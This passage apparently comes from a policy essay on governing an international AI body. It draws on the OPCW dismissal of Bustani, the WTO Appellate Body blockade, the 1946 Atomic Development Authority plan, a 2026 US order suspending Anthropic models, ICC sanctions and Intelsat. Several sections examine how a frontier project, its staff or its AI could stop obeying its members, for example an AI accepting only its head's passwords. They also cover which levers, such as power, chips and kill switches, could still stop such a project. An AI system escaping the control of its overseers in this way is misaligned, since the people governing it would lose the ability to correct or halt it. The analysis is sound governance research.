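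Bustani told that session that the American dues for 2002 came to €12 million and that the United States had already paid half (OPCW, *Statement by the Director-General at the Special Session of the Conference*, 2002). If €12 million was 22 percent of the budget, the missing €6 million would have paid for about six weeks of work. The other members could have covered it with a modest reserve, but some observers suspected that they supported the motion in order to protect the organization's income.

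On April 22, 2002, the members dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions and two states absent, according to the OPCW's *Report of the First Special Session of the Conference* (2002). Brazil, China, Russia, Mexico, Cuba, Iran and Belarus voted against. Most of Europe voted in favour. France abstained, as did many African, Asian and Latin American states.

### The same vote under other rules

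The chemical weapons treaty contained no procedure for dismissing a Director-General. Bustani's assistant thought dismissal would require the votes of two-thirds of all members. The session instead used its normal rule for important decisions, which requires two-thirds of members "present and voting" and excludes abstentions. The OPCW had 145 members at the time, and the result depended heavily on whether those who were absent or abstained counted.

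| Rule for removal | Votes needed | Result with 48 in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of votes for and against (the rule used) | 37 of 55 | Removed |
| More than half of those voting or abstaining | 50 of 98 | Stays |
| More than half of all members | 73 of 145 | Stays |
| Two-thirds of all members | 97 of 145 | Stays |

The 48 votes to remove Bustani were 87 percent of those cast for or against, 49 percent of the states that voted or abstained, and 33 percent of the membership. With seven states opposed, 14 votes in favour would have been enough if everyone else had abstained. Bustani would have kept his post if 18 of the abstaining states had voted against the United States. The Executive Council's earlier vote, which failed, would have passed under the session's rule, because 17 of the 22 votes cast for or against were in favour, more than two-thirds.

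Governments might have voted differently under another rule. If abstaining had helped Bustani, the United States would have pressed the abstainers harder, and it needed only two more votes for a majority of the states taking part. Counting all members still gives a head more protection, because a state that wants the head removed has to win votes for removal instead of persuading others to abstain.

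Brazilian newspapers alleged that the United States had offered to pay some members' overdue contributions in return for their votes, which the State Department denied. Several states reportedly paid their arrears just before the vote, which allowed them to take part. An AI body should fix its list of eligible voters when a member first proposes a removal, so that nobody can add votes by paying off debts.

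A secret ballot would make it harder for a powerful state to punish governments that voted against it, or to check that it got the votes it paid for. Bustani, by contrast, refused to resign partly so that every government would have to state its position publicly. For an AI body, a secret ballot seems safer, because a government that depends on A for chips or military protection could vote to keep the head without A knowing.

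### The tribunal's ruling

Bustani took the case to the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies. The OPCW argued that the dismissal was a political decision outside the Tribunal's authority. The Tribunal rejected that argument in *Judgment No. 2232* of July 2003, treated the Director-General as an international civil servant, and set the dismissal aside.

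The judges reasoned that a fixed term protects a head's independence, because a head whom members could dismiss at will would be exposed to pressure and political change. They left open dismissal for grave misconduct, but only after the head had a chance to answer the charges before an independent and impartial body. Bustani had received no such hearing, and in their decision the members referred only vaguely to "lack of confidence".

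The Administrative Tribunal awarded him his lost salary up to May 2005, €50,000 for moral injury and €5,000 in costs. He had not asked for his job back, and by then the OPCW had a new Director-General. The OPCW had to pay, so the cost fell on all its members, including those that had opposed the dismissal. An award like this, made a year later, would not deter a state that badly wants to remove a head.

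The dismissal was probably a case of capture. One state led the campaign, appears to have threatened to withhold its dues, and obtained a decision that judges later found unlawful. However, other governments may honestly have wanted better management. It is unclear whether the dismissal changed any inspection, so it is stronger evidence that the state captured one decision than that it captured the whole organization.

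### Combining long terms with recall

The ruling makes long terms attractive, but an AI body's members also need to be able to remove a head who defies them. The model body could give its head a single six-year term and allow removal on two grounds, with one vote per state:

| Ground | What has to happen first | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Misconduct | Three outside judges hear the head's defence and find the charge proved | 11 of all 20 states |
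| Loss of confidence, only in a body that builds AI | Members give written reasons and the head answers them at a hearing | 14 of all 20 states |

The treaty should define misconduct. Douglas Scott of the Markland Group, a Canadian disarmament organization, told delegates in 2002 that proper grounds for dismissing Bustani would have been corruption, ignoring the members' directions or exceeding his legal powers. The treaty for an AI body could also list taking instructions from a government and hiding test results from the board.

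Members should not be able to dismiss the head of an inspectorate over a loss of confidence, since inspectors who do their work well will annoy powerful members. They should have that power at a body that builds frontier AI, because its head could be reckless without breaking any rule. A court might object to dismissal without proven misconduct, and writing the power into the treaty and the head's contract would reduce that risk but not remove it. The MIRI draft treaty also provides for a Director-General whom members can recall.

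Under these rules, A would need the support of at least ten other states to dismiss the head, even after a finding of misconduct. The third of the membership that removed Bustani would be about seven states in the model body. If the model body instead required two-thirds of the votes cast for and against, A and B could dismiss the head over one state's opposition whenever the other 17 abstained.

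Equal votes also make it harder for A to protect a head who favours it. With weighted votes and a two-thirds threshold, A and one middle payer could block a removal. With one vote per state, A would need six other states to block a vote of no confidence and nine to block a removal for misconduct.

A head accused of ignoring a stop order should not stay in charge of the computers during the hearing. Eleven states could therefore suspend the head for up to 60 days while a deputy takes over, but only once on the same charges. The members should also be able to halt a training run without proving that anyone has misbehaved, so that an urgent decision about a dangerous system does not have to wait for a disciplinary case.

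The choice of deputy also matters, because a state will find it easier to remove a head if it expects to prefer the deputy. After Bustani's dismissal, his deputy, John Gee, ran the OPCW. Gee was from Australia, which had voted for the dismissal, and an American official called Bustani's earlier attempt to remove Gee "the straw that broke the camel's back". Nothing suggests that Gee acted improperly. The rules could require a deputy to be named at the start of each term and bar that person from becoming the next head.

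### How empty posts closed the Appellate Body

The OPCW went three months without a Director-General. Members had set June 10 as the deadline for appointing a successor, but they did not choose Rogelio Pfirter, a former Argentine official, until July 25. The delay did limited damage because a deputy could act, whereas a court that needs several judges can stop altogether when seats are vacant.

The WTO's Appellate Body had seven members, three of whom had to hear each appeal. Members served four-year terms, renewable once. WTO members had to appoint them by consensus. The rules also required WTO members to fill vacancies "as they arise", according to Steptoe's *Tensions between consensus and voting in WTO decision making*.

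In the summer of 2017, the United States began blocking every appointment to the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, insisting that members first address its complaints about the body. The number of judges fell as their terms ended. When two of the last three left on December 10, 2019, the Appellate Body could no longer hear new appeals. The last judge's term ended in November 2020.

The vacancies also weakened the panels that make the initial rulings. A ruling cannot take effect while an appeal is pending, so a government that loses can appeal to a court with no judges and leave the case there. By December 2024, 31 cases were waiting in this way, according to *Breaking the Impasse of Appointing Members of the WTO Appellate Body* (Pan, 2025).

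On November 24, 2026, Colombia proposed on behalf of 132 members to start filling the posts. It was the group's 102nd such proposal, and the United States again refused, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The United States complains that the judges created obligations that members had never agreed to, and says it has identified 56 examples between 2000 and 2019. In April 2026 it argued that limits on the judges protect the United States from rules that Congress has not approved, according to USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026).

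If the complaint is right, the judges exceeded their mandate. But that would be runaway autonomy only if the members jointly opposed it, and most of them want the court back. Members can also remedy the problem jointly by adopting binding interpretations of the WTO agreements, but the United States used a remedy that needed no other member's support.

The WTO's founders made sure that a losing state could not veto a ruling, but they let any state block the appointment of judges. That power proved greater than a veto over any single ruling. An AI body could make the same mistake if it let inspections go ahead without a vote but required consensus to appoint the chief inspector.

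### Filling a post when members disagree

Some lawyers believe WTO members could already appoint judges by majority vote. The WTO's founding agreement allows voting when consensus fails, and Steptoe argues that the Ministerial Conference, the WTO's highest body, could use this power. Geraldo Vidigal, a trade lawyer, replies that the consensus rule for disputes still applies, and that it may exist so that no member has to accept a judge it finds unacceptable.

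No government has formally proposed appointing judges by vote. Many governments value the influence that consensus gives them on other subjects and fear that one vote would lead to more. Pan supports majority appointment as a backup, but warns that the United States might then try to block the court's budget and refuse to take part in its cases. He suggests appointing fewer than seven judges to make clear that the vote is an emergency measure. Some members have meanwhile agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves, but this does not cover appeals involving a state that has not joined.

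The founders of an AI body can avoid the legal argument by writing a fallback into the treaty. There are several options, each with a drawback.

Longer, staggered terms would let the body work for longer when a state blocks appointments. If seven judges each served a single seven-year term and one left every year, a complete block would take more than four years to reduce them below three. The Appellate Body lasted about two and a half years under its block. Members could also elect substitutes in advance to fill posts as they became empty. But knowledge of AI goes out of date quickly, so members would have to renew the list of substitutes every few years, and a state could block the renewal too.

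Under a holdover rule, officials stay in their posts until their successors take over. Had the WTO used one, the three judges still serving in early December 2019 could have stayed, and the United States would have had a reason to agree to replacements. But a state can also use the rule to keep a friendly official in office by blocking every successor, so a holdover for the head of an AI body should last no more than about six months.

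Majority appointment after a deadline is the most reliable fallback. If the members of the model body had not agreed on a head within 90 days, 11 states could choose one. To meet Vidigal's concern, the rules could also let states reject a person without leaving the post empty. For example, an independent committee could propose five candidates, and A, B, the middle payers as a group and the small payers as a group could each strike out one, which would always leave at least one. The remaining candidate might be the one everyone expected to be weakest, so the committee should propose only people it would be content to see appointed.

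The acting head of an inspectorate should keep full authority over inspections until the new head arrives. Otherwise, a state could avoid a visit by keeping the job vacant. In a body that builds AI, the acting head should be able to secure or shut down systems but not start a large training run.

### Hiring staff or borrowing them

The body pays and promotes the staff it hires directly. Seconded staff are on loan from a government or company, which often keeps paying them and takes them back afterwards. The chemical weapons treaty forbids OPCW staff to take instructions from any government, but a seconded inspector who expects to return to a national ministry has reason to consider its wishes even without being told to.

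Governments also want information. Bustani told the members that one state had tried to make him hand over a copy of every inspection report, and that he had to resist political pressure when choosing his senior team. Seconded staff could quietly pass these reports to their governments. In an AI inspectorate, they might learn where a rival keeps its most valuable model weights.

Seconded staff are also a contribution in kind, which a member can withdraw. If one member lent 30 of an inspectorate's 100 inspectors, it could call them home in a dispute and cut inspections by almost a third while still paying its dues in full. A reserve fund would not solve this quickly, because replacements need training and security checks.

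An AI body would almost certainly need to borrow experts at first. Most of the people who can run a frontier data centre work for a few companies in a few countries, and those companies can pay far more than an international civil service. The body could use borrowed specialists to train its inspectors and build its tools, but leave decisions about where to inspect and what to report to its own staff. It could also limit the share of borrowed staff from any one country, counting government and company employees together, and apply the limit to each team. Borrowed inspectors should never inspect a former employer.

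If the body hires all its staff directly, member governments can lose a source of warning about what it is doing, because staff from many countries can become loyal to the organization itself, as Bradford and her colleagues observed of other institutions. In a body that builds AI, members could instead send observers, chosen by several states, who can read the computer usage records and safety tests but have no authority over the staff. The observers would report to all the members at once, so that no member could learn of a dangerous or promising training run before the others.

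## Limiting what the host state can seize and what the body can do alone

Rules on funding, voting and appointments bind an international body only while no one can get away with ignoring them. A host state that takes the body's computers by force no longer needs a majority on the board to control them. The body itself can carry on after its members vote to stop it if it doesn't depend on them for money, staff or supplies. A treaty can forbid both, but someone still has to be able to enforce it.

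### The Atomic Development Authority

American officials tried to solve the problem of seizure in 1946, when they planned an international body to run the world's dangerous nuclear plants. The Secretary of State had asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, for a policy on atomic energy, and a board of consultants did most of the work. David Lilienthal, the head of a public power agency, led the board, which included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. Their report, published that March, rejected a system in which nations kept the plants and inspectors checked them. The same plants could make fuel or bomb material, so inspectors would have had to guess what a government meant to do with a plant it was allowed to run.

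The Acheson–Lilienthal report proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium, run every plant that could make bomb material, and do all research on atomic explosives. Governments and companies could do safer work under its licence, such as operating small research reactors. Any national plant for separating uranium would therefore break the rules, whatever its stated purpose. The Authority's staff would also know how to recognise a hidden plant, because they would have built plants of the same kind.

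The plants had to stand on some state's territory, and the Authority would have no army to defend them. The consultants therefore wanted to spread plants and stockpiles among countries to keep a strategic balance. If one state seized those on its soil, the others would have similar ones on theirs. A seizure would also be obvious, so other governments would be warned before the offender could turn the material into bombs.

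President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission that June. Baruch kept the Authority but thought a warning was not enough. He wanted the treaty to punish a list of violations, including the seizure of the Authority's plants, and he insisted that no state be able to use its Security Council veto to protect itself. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only when the control system was working.

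Acheson thought the demand for punishment added nothing to the treaty and would almost certainly prevent Soviet acceptance. He had a point, since punishing a great power would have meant war, and governments were unlikely to let a voting rule decide whether they went to war. Baruch's rule would still have had some value, because without it a violator could have lawfully blocked the Council from even condemning the seizure.

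Five days after Baruch spoke, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed reversing Baruch's order, so that states would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and would work out controls later. He defended the veto as the basis of cooperation among the great powers. The Soviet government also objected that an Authority owning mines and plants on its territory would interfere in its economy, and that the United States would keep its bombs while everyone else submitted to control. In March 1947 Gromyko added that the Soviet Union could not count on the goodwill of the majority that would run the Authority.

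The Soviet fear of capture was reasonable, given how the Commission voted. At the end of 1946, it approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The talks produced no agreement, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Stalin had been building one all along, so he might have refused a better plan too.

### Spreading an AI body's sites

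A balance of plants works less well for AI. Suppose the members of the model body have 100 units of computing power, of which A has 60, B has 20 and the rest share 20. The body itself has another 40. The table shows what happens if A seizes every site on its territory.

| Where the body's 40 units are | A after the seizure | Everyone else, including the body |
|---|---|---|
| All in A | 100 | 40 |
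| Four equal sites, one of them in A | 70 | 70 |
| Four equal sites, none in A | 60 | 80 |

Equal sites produce an equal result only if the other nineteen members act together. B alone would have 30 units, including the site on its own territory, against A's 70. A drafter who wants a balance should put the body's sites mainly in states that already own less.

Model weights are a harder problem because a thief can copy them. A state that seized a plutonium plant got only that plant, whereas a state that seizes one of four data centres may get the whole AI system and can run it on its own computers the same day. It may not even need to seize the site openly, since a technician could copy the weights secretly and the other members would get no warning. Keeping a complete copy at each site prevents a host from gaining a monopoly by seizing its own site, but it also gives every host a chance to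 steal the system.

An inspectorate is much easier to protect because it can store encrypted copies of its files in several countries and meet outside the host state. In 1988, the UN General Assembly moved its debate to Geneva after the United States refused Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader, a visa to address it in New York.

### The June 2026 order

A host state can also disable an AI system without sending anyone to the building. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to suspend access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) explains that Anthropic could not reliably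 sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone.

The government was worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the technique could make a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique had turned up only minor, known software flaws, which other public models could also find.

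The legal basis was probably export control law. The Commerce Department can require a company to get a licence by sending it a letter, without public consultation, and it counts giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country. Rozenshtein finds this authority plausible but doubts that using a model over the internet is an export. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog also describes the law as a poor fit. These doubts made no practical difference, because Anthropic complied the same evening and the department lifted the restrictions on June 30, sooner than a court would normally have decided a lawsuit.

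Foreign governments had no say in this. The European Union negotiated for weeks for access to Mythos, received an offer in early June and lost it days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). When the Commerce Department first relaxed the order, on June 26, it allowed only American organizations to use Mythos. An international inspectorate that tested models through a company's servers could lose its access in the same way.

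Ten days before the order, President Trump had set up voluntary safety testing for new models through an executive order stating that it imposed no licensing requirement. Later in June, OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models at the government's request, and in July it reportedly got permission for a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that these steps amount to licensing because companies have seen what may happen if they refuse a request. The government finished its testing framework in August but did not publish it. In October it was still unclear whether the framework stopped companies from sharing models with other governments (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

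Suppose the model body trains AI in A and has 500 staff, 150 of them A's nationals. If A issued the same order, only those 150 would be allowed to use the body's systems. The board, budget and head would formally stay the same, but A's citizens would be running the project.

The body might have some legal protection that Anthropic lacked, because host states usually promise international organizations inviolable premises and immunity from suit in local courts. But A could send its order to the company that supplies the body's cloud computing, which has no such immunity. A might also take control of the supply of computing power. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how the US president might use the Defense Production Act to do this, so that nobody outside a government project could train frontier AI. Whether the president could do so without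 the approval of Congress or the courts is contested.

A host that uses such powers may lose foreign business. *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) cites a technology industry source who told Axios that foreign customers would hesitate to commit to American AI if they thought Washington could switch it off. Rozenshtein thought the government wanted a quick settlement partly for this reason. Commercial pressure may therefore have helped to end the order, but it would matter less to a host that believed the system it was seizing would decide a war.

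### Sanctions on the International Criminal Court

Even if the body moves to a neutral country, states whose companies supply it can still disrupt its work. The International Criminal Court, which tries people for war crimes and other atrocities, is in the Netherlands, and the United States is not one of its 125 members. The United States objects to the court's investigations of American and Israeli officials, and in February 2025 it sanctioned the chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. Khan's bank accounts were closed and Microsoft cancelled his court email address, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Cut off by their banks and even iced out by Alexa*.

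Companies that support a person under sanctions risk heavy American fines, and their staff risk prison, so many stop dealing with that person. Newsday reported that Kimberly Prost, a sanctioned Canadian judge at the International Criminal Court, bought an e-book that later vanished from her device. The United States kept adding names, and in August 2026 it added the court's president, Tomoko Akane, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ICC’s ‘deep concern’ at fresh US sanctions* (2026).

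On October 9, 2026, the United States imposed sanctions on the court as a whole. The sanctions cut it off from American banks and technology companies and the US dollar, and give American businesses six months to end their dealings with it (Quell, *‘Piece by piece’*, 2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the aim was to cripple the court's ability to act against the United States. Akane said the court would carry out its mandate in full. Eight allied governments, including the Netherlands, Japan and the United Kingdom, said they strongly disagreed with the sanctions.

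The case differs from capture because the United States is trying to disable the court more than to direct its decisions. But the threat could still influence other institutions. In Anderson's *US sanctions* (2026), the scholar Benjamin Thorne suggests that Washington may see the court as a test case. The director of an AI inspectorate who had seen this might hesitate to publish a damaging report about an American company. Patryk Labuda, a professor of international law, told Courthouse News that the earlier sanctions had in some ways strengthened the court's credibility, but the court still needs to pay its staff and run its computers.

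The Dutch government has discussed using the EU's blocking statute, which can forbid European companies to comply with the American measures. The statute might keep a Dutch bank working for the court, but it cannot make an American company deliver anything. That is the larger problem for an AI body. A court can move its email and case files to European software, at some cost, but a body that trains frontier AI cannot easily replace American-designed chips.

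Sanctions would also weaken the protection a reserve gives. If the model body held its $1 billion in dollars and A controlled the dollar, the reserve might be useless just when A stopped paying. A could also block the other nineteen members' payments. The body should therefore hold several currencies in banks outside A, run essential software on its own machines and sign contracts in advance with replacement suppliers. It should also assume it will have very little time to adjust, because although the court got six months, Anthropic got only a few hours.

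### How a project could become a world government

The opposite danger is a body that nobody can cut off. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note by MacAskill and Hadshar, argues that the first project to build AGI could become the government of the world in practice, even if nobody designed it for that. They describe the note as work in progress and hold its recommendations weakly. The argument has four steps:

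1. The project can make its AI do what it wants. It then has to decide whose instructions the AI follows, and the obvious answer is the project's own governing board.
2. The AI improves AI research, which produces better AI, which speeds up research again. This feedback, called an intelligence explosion, quickly leads to superintelligence.
3. The project's lead becomes so large that, unless others act fast, it could dominate everyone else. It might automate almost the whole economy, disarm other states without bloodshed and stop rivals from building superintelligence.
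4. From then on, the project decides what happens next. It could hand power back, for example by publishing the model weights, but nobody could make it do so.

MacAskill and Hadshar think a private company is the least likely to get this far, because its government can watch it and take it over by force. Other states might restrain a government's project by threatening war or withholding chipmaking equipment. A consortium of governments would be the hardest to restrain, since it could include the whole chip supply chain and would leave fewer powerful states outside. Admitting more members to protect a project from capture could therefore make it more dangerous to non-members.

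Runaway autonomy would mean that the staff, or the AI itself, had stopped obeying the board. It would not include rule by the consortium's members, because they would still control the project. A vote to dismiss the head would achieve little if the AI accepted only the head's passwords. Members would also be less protected if AI replaced 900 of a project's thousand researchers, because only a hundred would be left who could resign or warn the outside world.

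The note argues that sharing control reduces the risk of autocracy. It supposes that at any time a democratic country has a 20 percent chance of having a leader with authoritarian impulses. If the leaders of four countries would have to conspire to take over the project, the chance that all four are willing is 0.2⁴, or 0.16 percent. This calculation assumes that the four are independent, although authoritarian movements often spread from one country to another. It also assumes that all four are needed. If the host can seize the computers and weights alone, one leader is enough and the risk returns to 20 percent, whatever the voting rules are.

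MacAskill and Hadshar also want the founding arrangement to be temporary, with a binding agreement to renegotiate it after some years. Such an agreement is sensible for most organizations but offers weak protection against the one they describe, because if superintelligence arrived in year four of a seven-year agreement, whoever controlled it in year seven would have no need to bargain.

### Whether the premises hold

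The argument's strength depends on how fast AI improves, how long that continues, how far one project pulls ahead, and how little that project needs anyone else.

Evidence from 2026 gives some support to the argument about speed. At the rate the UN's scientific panel reported, the complexity of the tasks AI can handle would grow 11- to 64-fold in two years. AI also writes most of the code at the leading companies and does a growing share of their research. But those companies still depend on people. Rozenshtein warned that the June order could bar some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix its model, which would not be a problem if AI could already do their work. Researchers also have to test ideas on scarce chips, so progress might slow even if AI produced a hundred times as many ideas. Estimates of how long an intelligence explosion would last are still guesses.

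The premise of a single dominant project fits the present least well. Three American companies lead in frontier AI, with others in the United States and China behind them. In June, Anthropic defended itself by saying that its rivals' models could already do what had alarmed the government, which a project with an unassailable lead would be unlikely to say. But a small lead in time could grow into a large one during an intelligence explosion. A treaty could also create a dominant project by law, since MAGIC, the proposed sole developer, would not have to outrun its competitors if it persuaded every state to ban them.

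Frontier projects are also still far from self-sufficient. Anthropic relies on Amazon for much of its computing power. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Most of those chips come from Taiwan, and much of their memory comes from South Korea. A new chip factory takes years to build. Even a fairly large consortium could lack part of this supply chain. The eight countries that MacAskill and Hadshar consider likely members include the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, but not Taiwan.

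Cutting off chips works slowly, however, because the ones already delivered keep running. If better methods tripled what the body got from each chip every year, it could do nine times as much work after two years with no new chips. While members waited for an embargo to take effect, the body's researchers could more than make up for the missing chips. Cutting off electricity works much faster. A large data centre needs hundreds of megawatts, and the state that supplies the power can stop the computers at once unless the site has its own power plant.

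So no body could escape its members in this way today, and one founded today would depend on other people's chips and power for years. The risk is that it gradually stops depending on them while its formal rules stay the same. A drafter can write limits into the treaty that members could check:

- The body may not own power plants, chip factories or the companies that run them.
- It may stock spare chips for repairs, but adding computing power needs a joint vote.
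- Its total computing power may not exceed a fixed share of what its members own outside it.
- Members keep enough experts of their own to understand its systems and to notice if it breaks these rules.

If companies outside the treaty grow faster, the limit on total computing power may cause the body to fall behind the developers it was meant to overtake. Some of its members would then want to lift the limit in a hurry, when they would be least able to judge the risk.

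### Open global investment

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes leaving AGI to one or more companies whose shares people and governments worldwide can buy, rather than creating an international developer. The companies would stay under the law of their home country, probably the United States. Bostrom thinks existing property and company law may be more robust than a new institution, and that investment would give rivals a peaceful way to share in the profits and the control.

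The host would keep the power to block unsafe products or halt development until a company met its safety standards. It would promise not to nationalize the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares. Because a government might break that promise, Bostrom suggests protections that oil and mining companies use in unstable countries. The company could hold some of its intellectual property through foreign subsidiaries, keep data centres and model weights abroad, and seek treaties that protect its investors. Rich and influential people in the host country would also own shares, so they would lose money if the government seized the company. As a last resort, other states could seize the data centres on their own territory.

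Bostrom compares his model with a project owned by the US government, using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). He estimates that the coefficient for share ownership worldwide is 0.90–0.92. If all Americans owned an AGI project equally and nobody else owned any of it, the coefficient would be about 0.96, because Americans are 4.2 percent of the world's population. By this measure, ownership through investment is slightly less unequal, but most people in poor countries would have almost no say under either model.

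Equal access to shares can still leave control unequal. In Bostrom's example, ordinary shares carry one vote each and a special class carries 1,000. If special shares made up 1 percent of the total, they would carry 91 percent of the votes. He suggests that no country should own more than perhaps 20 percent of the company. That cap would need to apply to votes as well as shares, or a country could control the company while owning little of it.

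A promise against expropriation would not have prevented the June order, because the United States took no shares, data centres or profits from Anthropic. Foreign investors would have kept everything they owned but lost the use of the models. The host could also forbid the company to send weights abroad. The Biden administration briefly put weights under export control before Trump rescinded the rule. Any weights kept abroad as protection therefore have to be there before a dispute begins, but a worried government might see the transfer itself as a reason to intervene.

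The order also gives Bostrom some support. It lasted less than three weeks, and both sides had financial reasons to end it. Wider foreign ownership would have given more people such reasons. But the United States kept acting against the International Criminal Court despite the objections of its closest allies, so economic and diplomatic ties have limited influence on a government that has decided its security is at stake.

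MacAskill and Hadshar object that company boards were not designed to control political power. A chief executive with superintelligence could outwit or ignore the board. If the company became powerful enough, the government would probably step in anyway, hastily and without involving other countries. Other critics dislike giving a vast windfall to founders they think made the world less safe. Bostrom's model would let governments tax that windfall, but most of the tax would go to the host country.

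Bostrom concedes that ordinary regulation would be too slow for a rapid intelligence explosion. The company and the government might have to work very closely, with officials inside the company or a joint oversight board. That would help the host government stop a dangerous project, but also take over a useful one. He also accepts that rivals such as China might still build their own AGI. His main defence is that the realistic alternatives are worse, which is probably true of a secret national project. But for a state deciding whether to give up its own AI programme, shares in an American company are a poor substitute for a vote, because the host can overrule every shareholder.

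### The levers that survive

The table shows which levers remain if A seizes the sites on its territory, and which remain if a body that builds AI stops needing its members.

| Lever | After A seizes its sites | After the body stops needing its members |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping dues | Little effect, since A can pay for the sites itself | None |
| Votes and dismissals | The others can appoint a new head and continue elsewhere | Only as good as the force behind them |
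| Sites in other states | Some computers stay out of A's hands | Hosts can enter their sites, unless the body can resist them |
| Chip exports | Slow A down over years, if it cannot make its own | Slow the body down until it can make its own |
| Electricity | None over sites in A | Immediate, unless the body has its own supply |
| Members' own AI | Prevents A from having a monopoly | Helps only if it is nearly as capable as the body's |

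Control over electricity and physical access is the best means of stopping a body that defies its members, but the host state holds that control. Spreading the sites across several countries reduces the members' dependence on any one host but doesn't remove it. With four equal sites in four countries, a host acting alone can shut down only a quarter of the body's computers. But if the members order a complete stop and one host refuses, a quarter of the computers keep running. Shared kill switches and split model weights might let members stop the computers without each host's cooperation.

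The treaty should let members keep their own AI, because it is the only lever in the table that needs neither the host's consent nor a supplier's. The world would then have several projects that might race one another, instead of a sole developer. If drafters choose a sole developer anyway, they have to settle the limits on its power and chips at the founding, because each year of success makes members' objections easier to ignore.

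## Testing a US-led development project: the Intelsat for AGI draft

The United States began with 61 percent of the votes in the satellite organization Intelsat and accepted a limit of 40 percent less than nine years later. MacAskill has used Intelsat as the model for an international project to build AGI, in which the United States would again begin with a majority. His draft, "Intelsat for AGI", gives enough figures for votes and ownership to work out who could control the project. Whether a state with that much control would ever give it up is a harder question, and Intelsat's history bears on it.

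### How Intelsat began and changed

In 1960 the telephone company AT&T told American regulators that it planned a global satellite system. The US government disliked the idea, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by MacAskill and Hadshar. AT&T would probably have served rich countries, where most telephone traffic was, but the government wanted to reach poor countries and win them over from the Soviet Union. In 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company with three directors appointed by the president, to set up a satellite system with other countries.

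The United States had the money and technology to build the satellites alone, but it needed other countries to allow ground stations and agree on radio frequencies. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realized they couldn't, so they negotiated as a bloc to get the best terms available.

The result was an interim agreement signed in August 1964. The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) gave each member a quota that set both its payments and its votes. The United States had 61 percent, Britain 8.4, and France and West Germany 6.1 each. Later members could take no more than 17 percent between them, so the American share could not fall below about 50.6 percent.

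On fourteen important matters, the United States also needed 12.5 voting points from other members, or 8.5 on some of them after 60 days. The Europeans held 30.5 of the 39 points that the United States didn't hold, so they could block a decision at first if they stayed united. Canada, Australia and Japan held the other 8.5, enough to end the deadlock where the lower threshold applied. COMSAT managed the system, but a committee of members had to approve any contract worth more than $500,000.

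The interim agreement committed the members to negotiate a permanent replacement, which they hoped to have in force by January 1970. The interim rules would continue until the replacement took effect, so any delay favoured the United States. The talks took three conferences, and the new agreement took effect only in February 1973.

Under the new terms, printed in the United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), no member of the board could cast more than 40 percent of the votes, however much its country used the satellites. An important decision could pass with the support of either four or more governors holding two-thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors, regardless of how many votes they held. Under the first rule alone, the United States could have blocked any such decision with its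 40 percent. Because of the second, it needed three other governors to join it in blocking one. COMSAT's management contract ended after six years, and a director-general answerable to the board took over.

Intelsat later lost business to national and regional satellites and then to fibre-optic cables. Competition forced it to cut prices in rich countries, and its rules against price discrimination required it to cut them in poor countries too. With the Cold War over, the United States had less reason to support cheap service for the rest of the world. Change was still slow, and in 1997 Gleason, an official at the US telecommunications agency, testified that many participants liked things as they were. In 2001 the members transferred the business to a private company and kept a small intergovernmental body, which has 149 member states according to ITSO (2025).

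Customers could leave Intelsat for its competitors, which a sole developer of AGI would not have.

### Why the United States gave up control

According to Forethought, the United States traded later influence for speed and early control. It expected its technological lead to shrink, so it could get its best terms at the start, and it cared most about the early decisions, especially the type of satellite. It wanted geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator and work with simpler, cheaper ground stations, because they suited poor countries and the American military. By the time the permanent rules took effect, the United States had the system it wanted.

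The United States could still have refused to give up its majority. The 1971 agreement could not take effect without American consent, because it needed approval from two-thirds of the interim members, together holding two-thirds of the quotas. But the other members could leave on three months' notice, and a global network would have been of little use without their ground stations.

This bargain would be harder to repeat with AI. If AI speeds up AI research, the American lead might grow during the interim period, giving the United States less reason to compromise when the period ends. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge this possibility. The most important decision, about whose instructions a superintelligent system follows, might also come during that period. The United States could choose a satellite design in 1965 and still leave its partners plenty to decide in 1973, but there might be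 much less left to share after a project had built superintelligence.

Military uses are another obstacle. The armed forces had their own satellites for secret communications, so sharing control of Intelsat had little effect on them. A state could use AGI for intelligence, cyberattacks and weapons research, and its generals would probably object to partners having a say in it.

The United States depends on its allies more for AI than it did for satellites, because it needs Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories to make the most advanced chips. This gives allies more bargaining power than the Europeans had in 1964, but that advantage will shrink if the United States builds its own factories or already owns enough chips to finish the project.

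### Who would own the project

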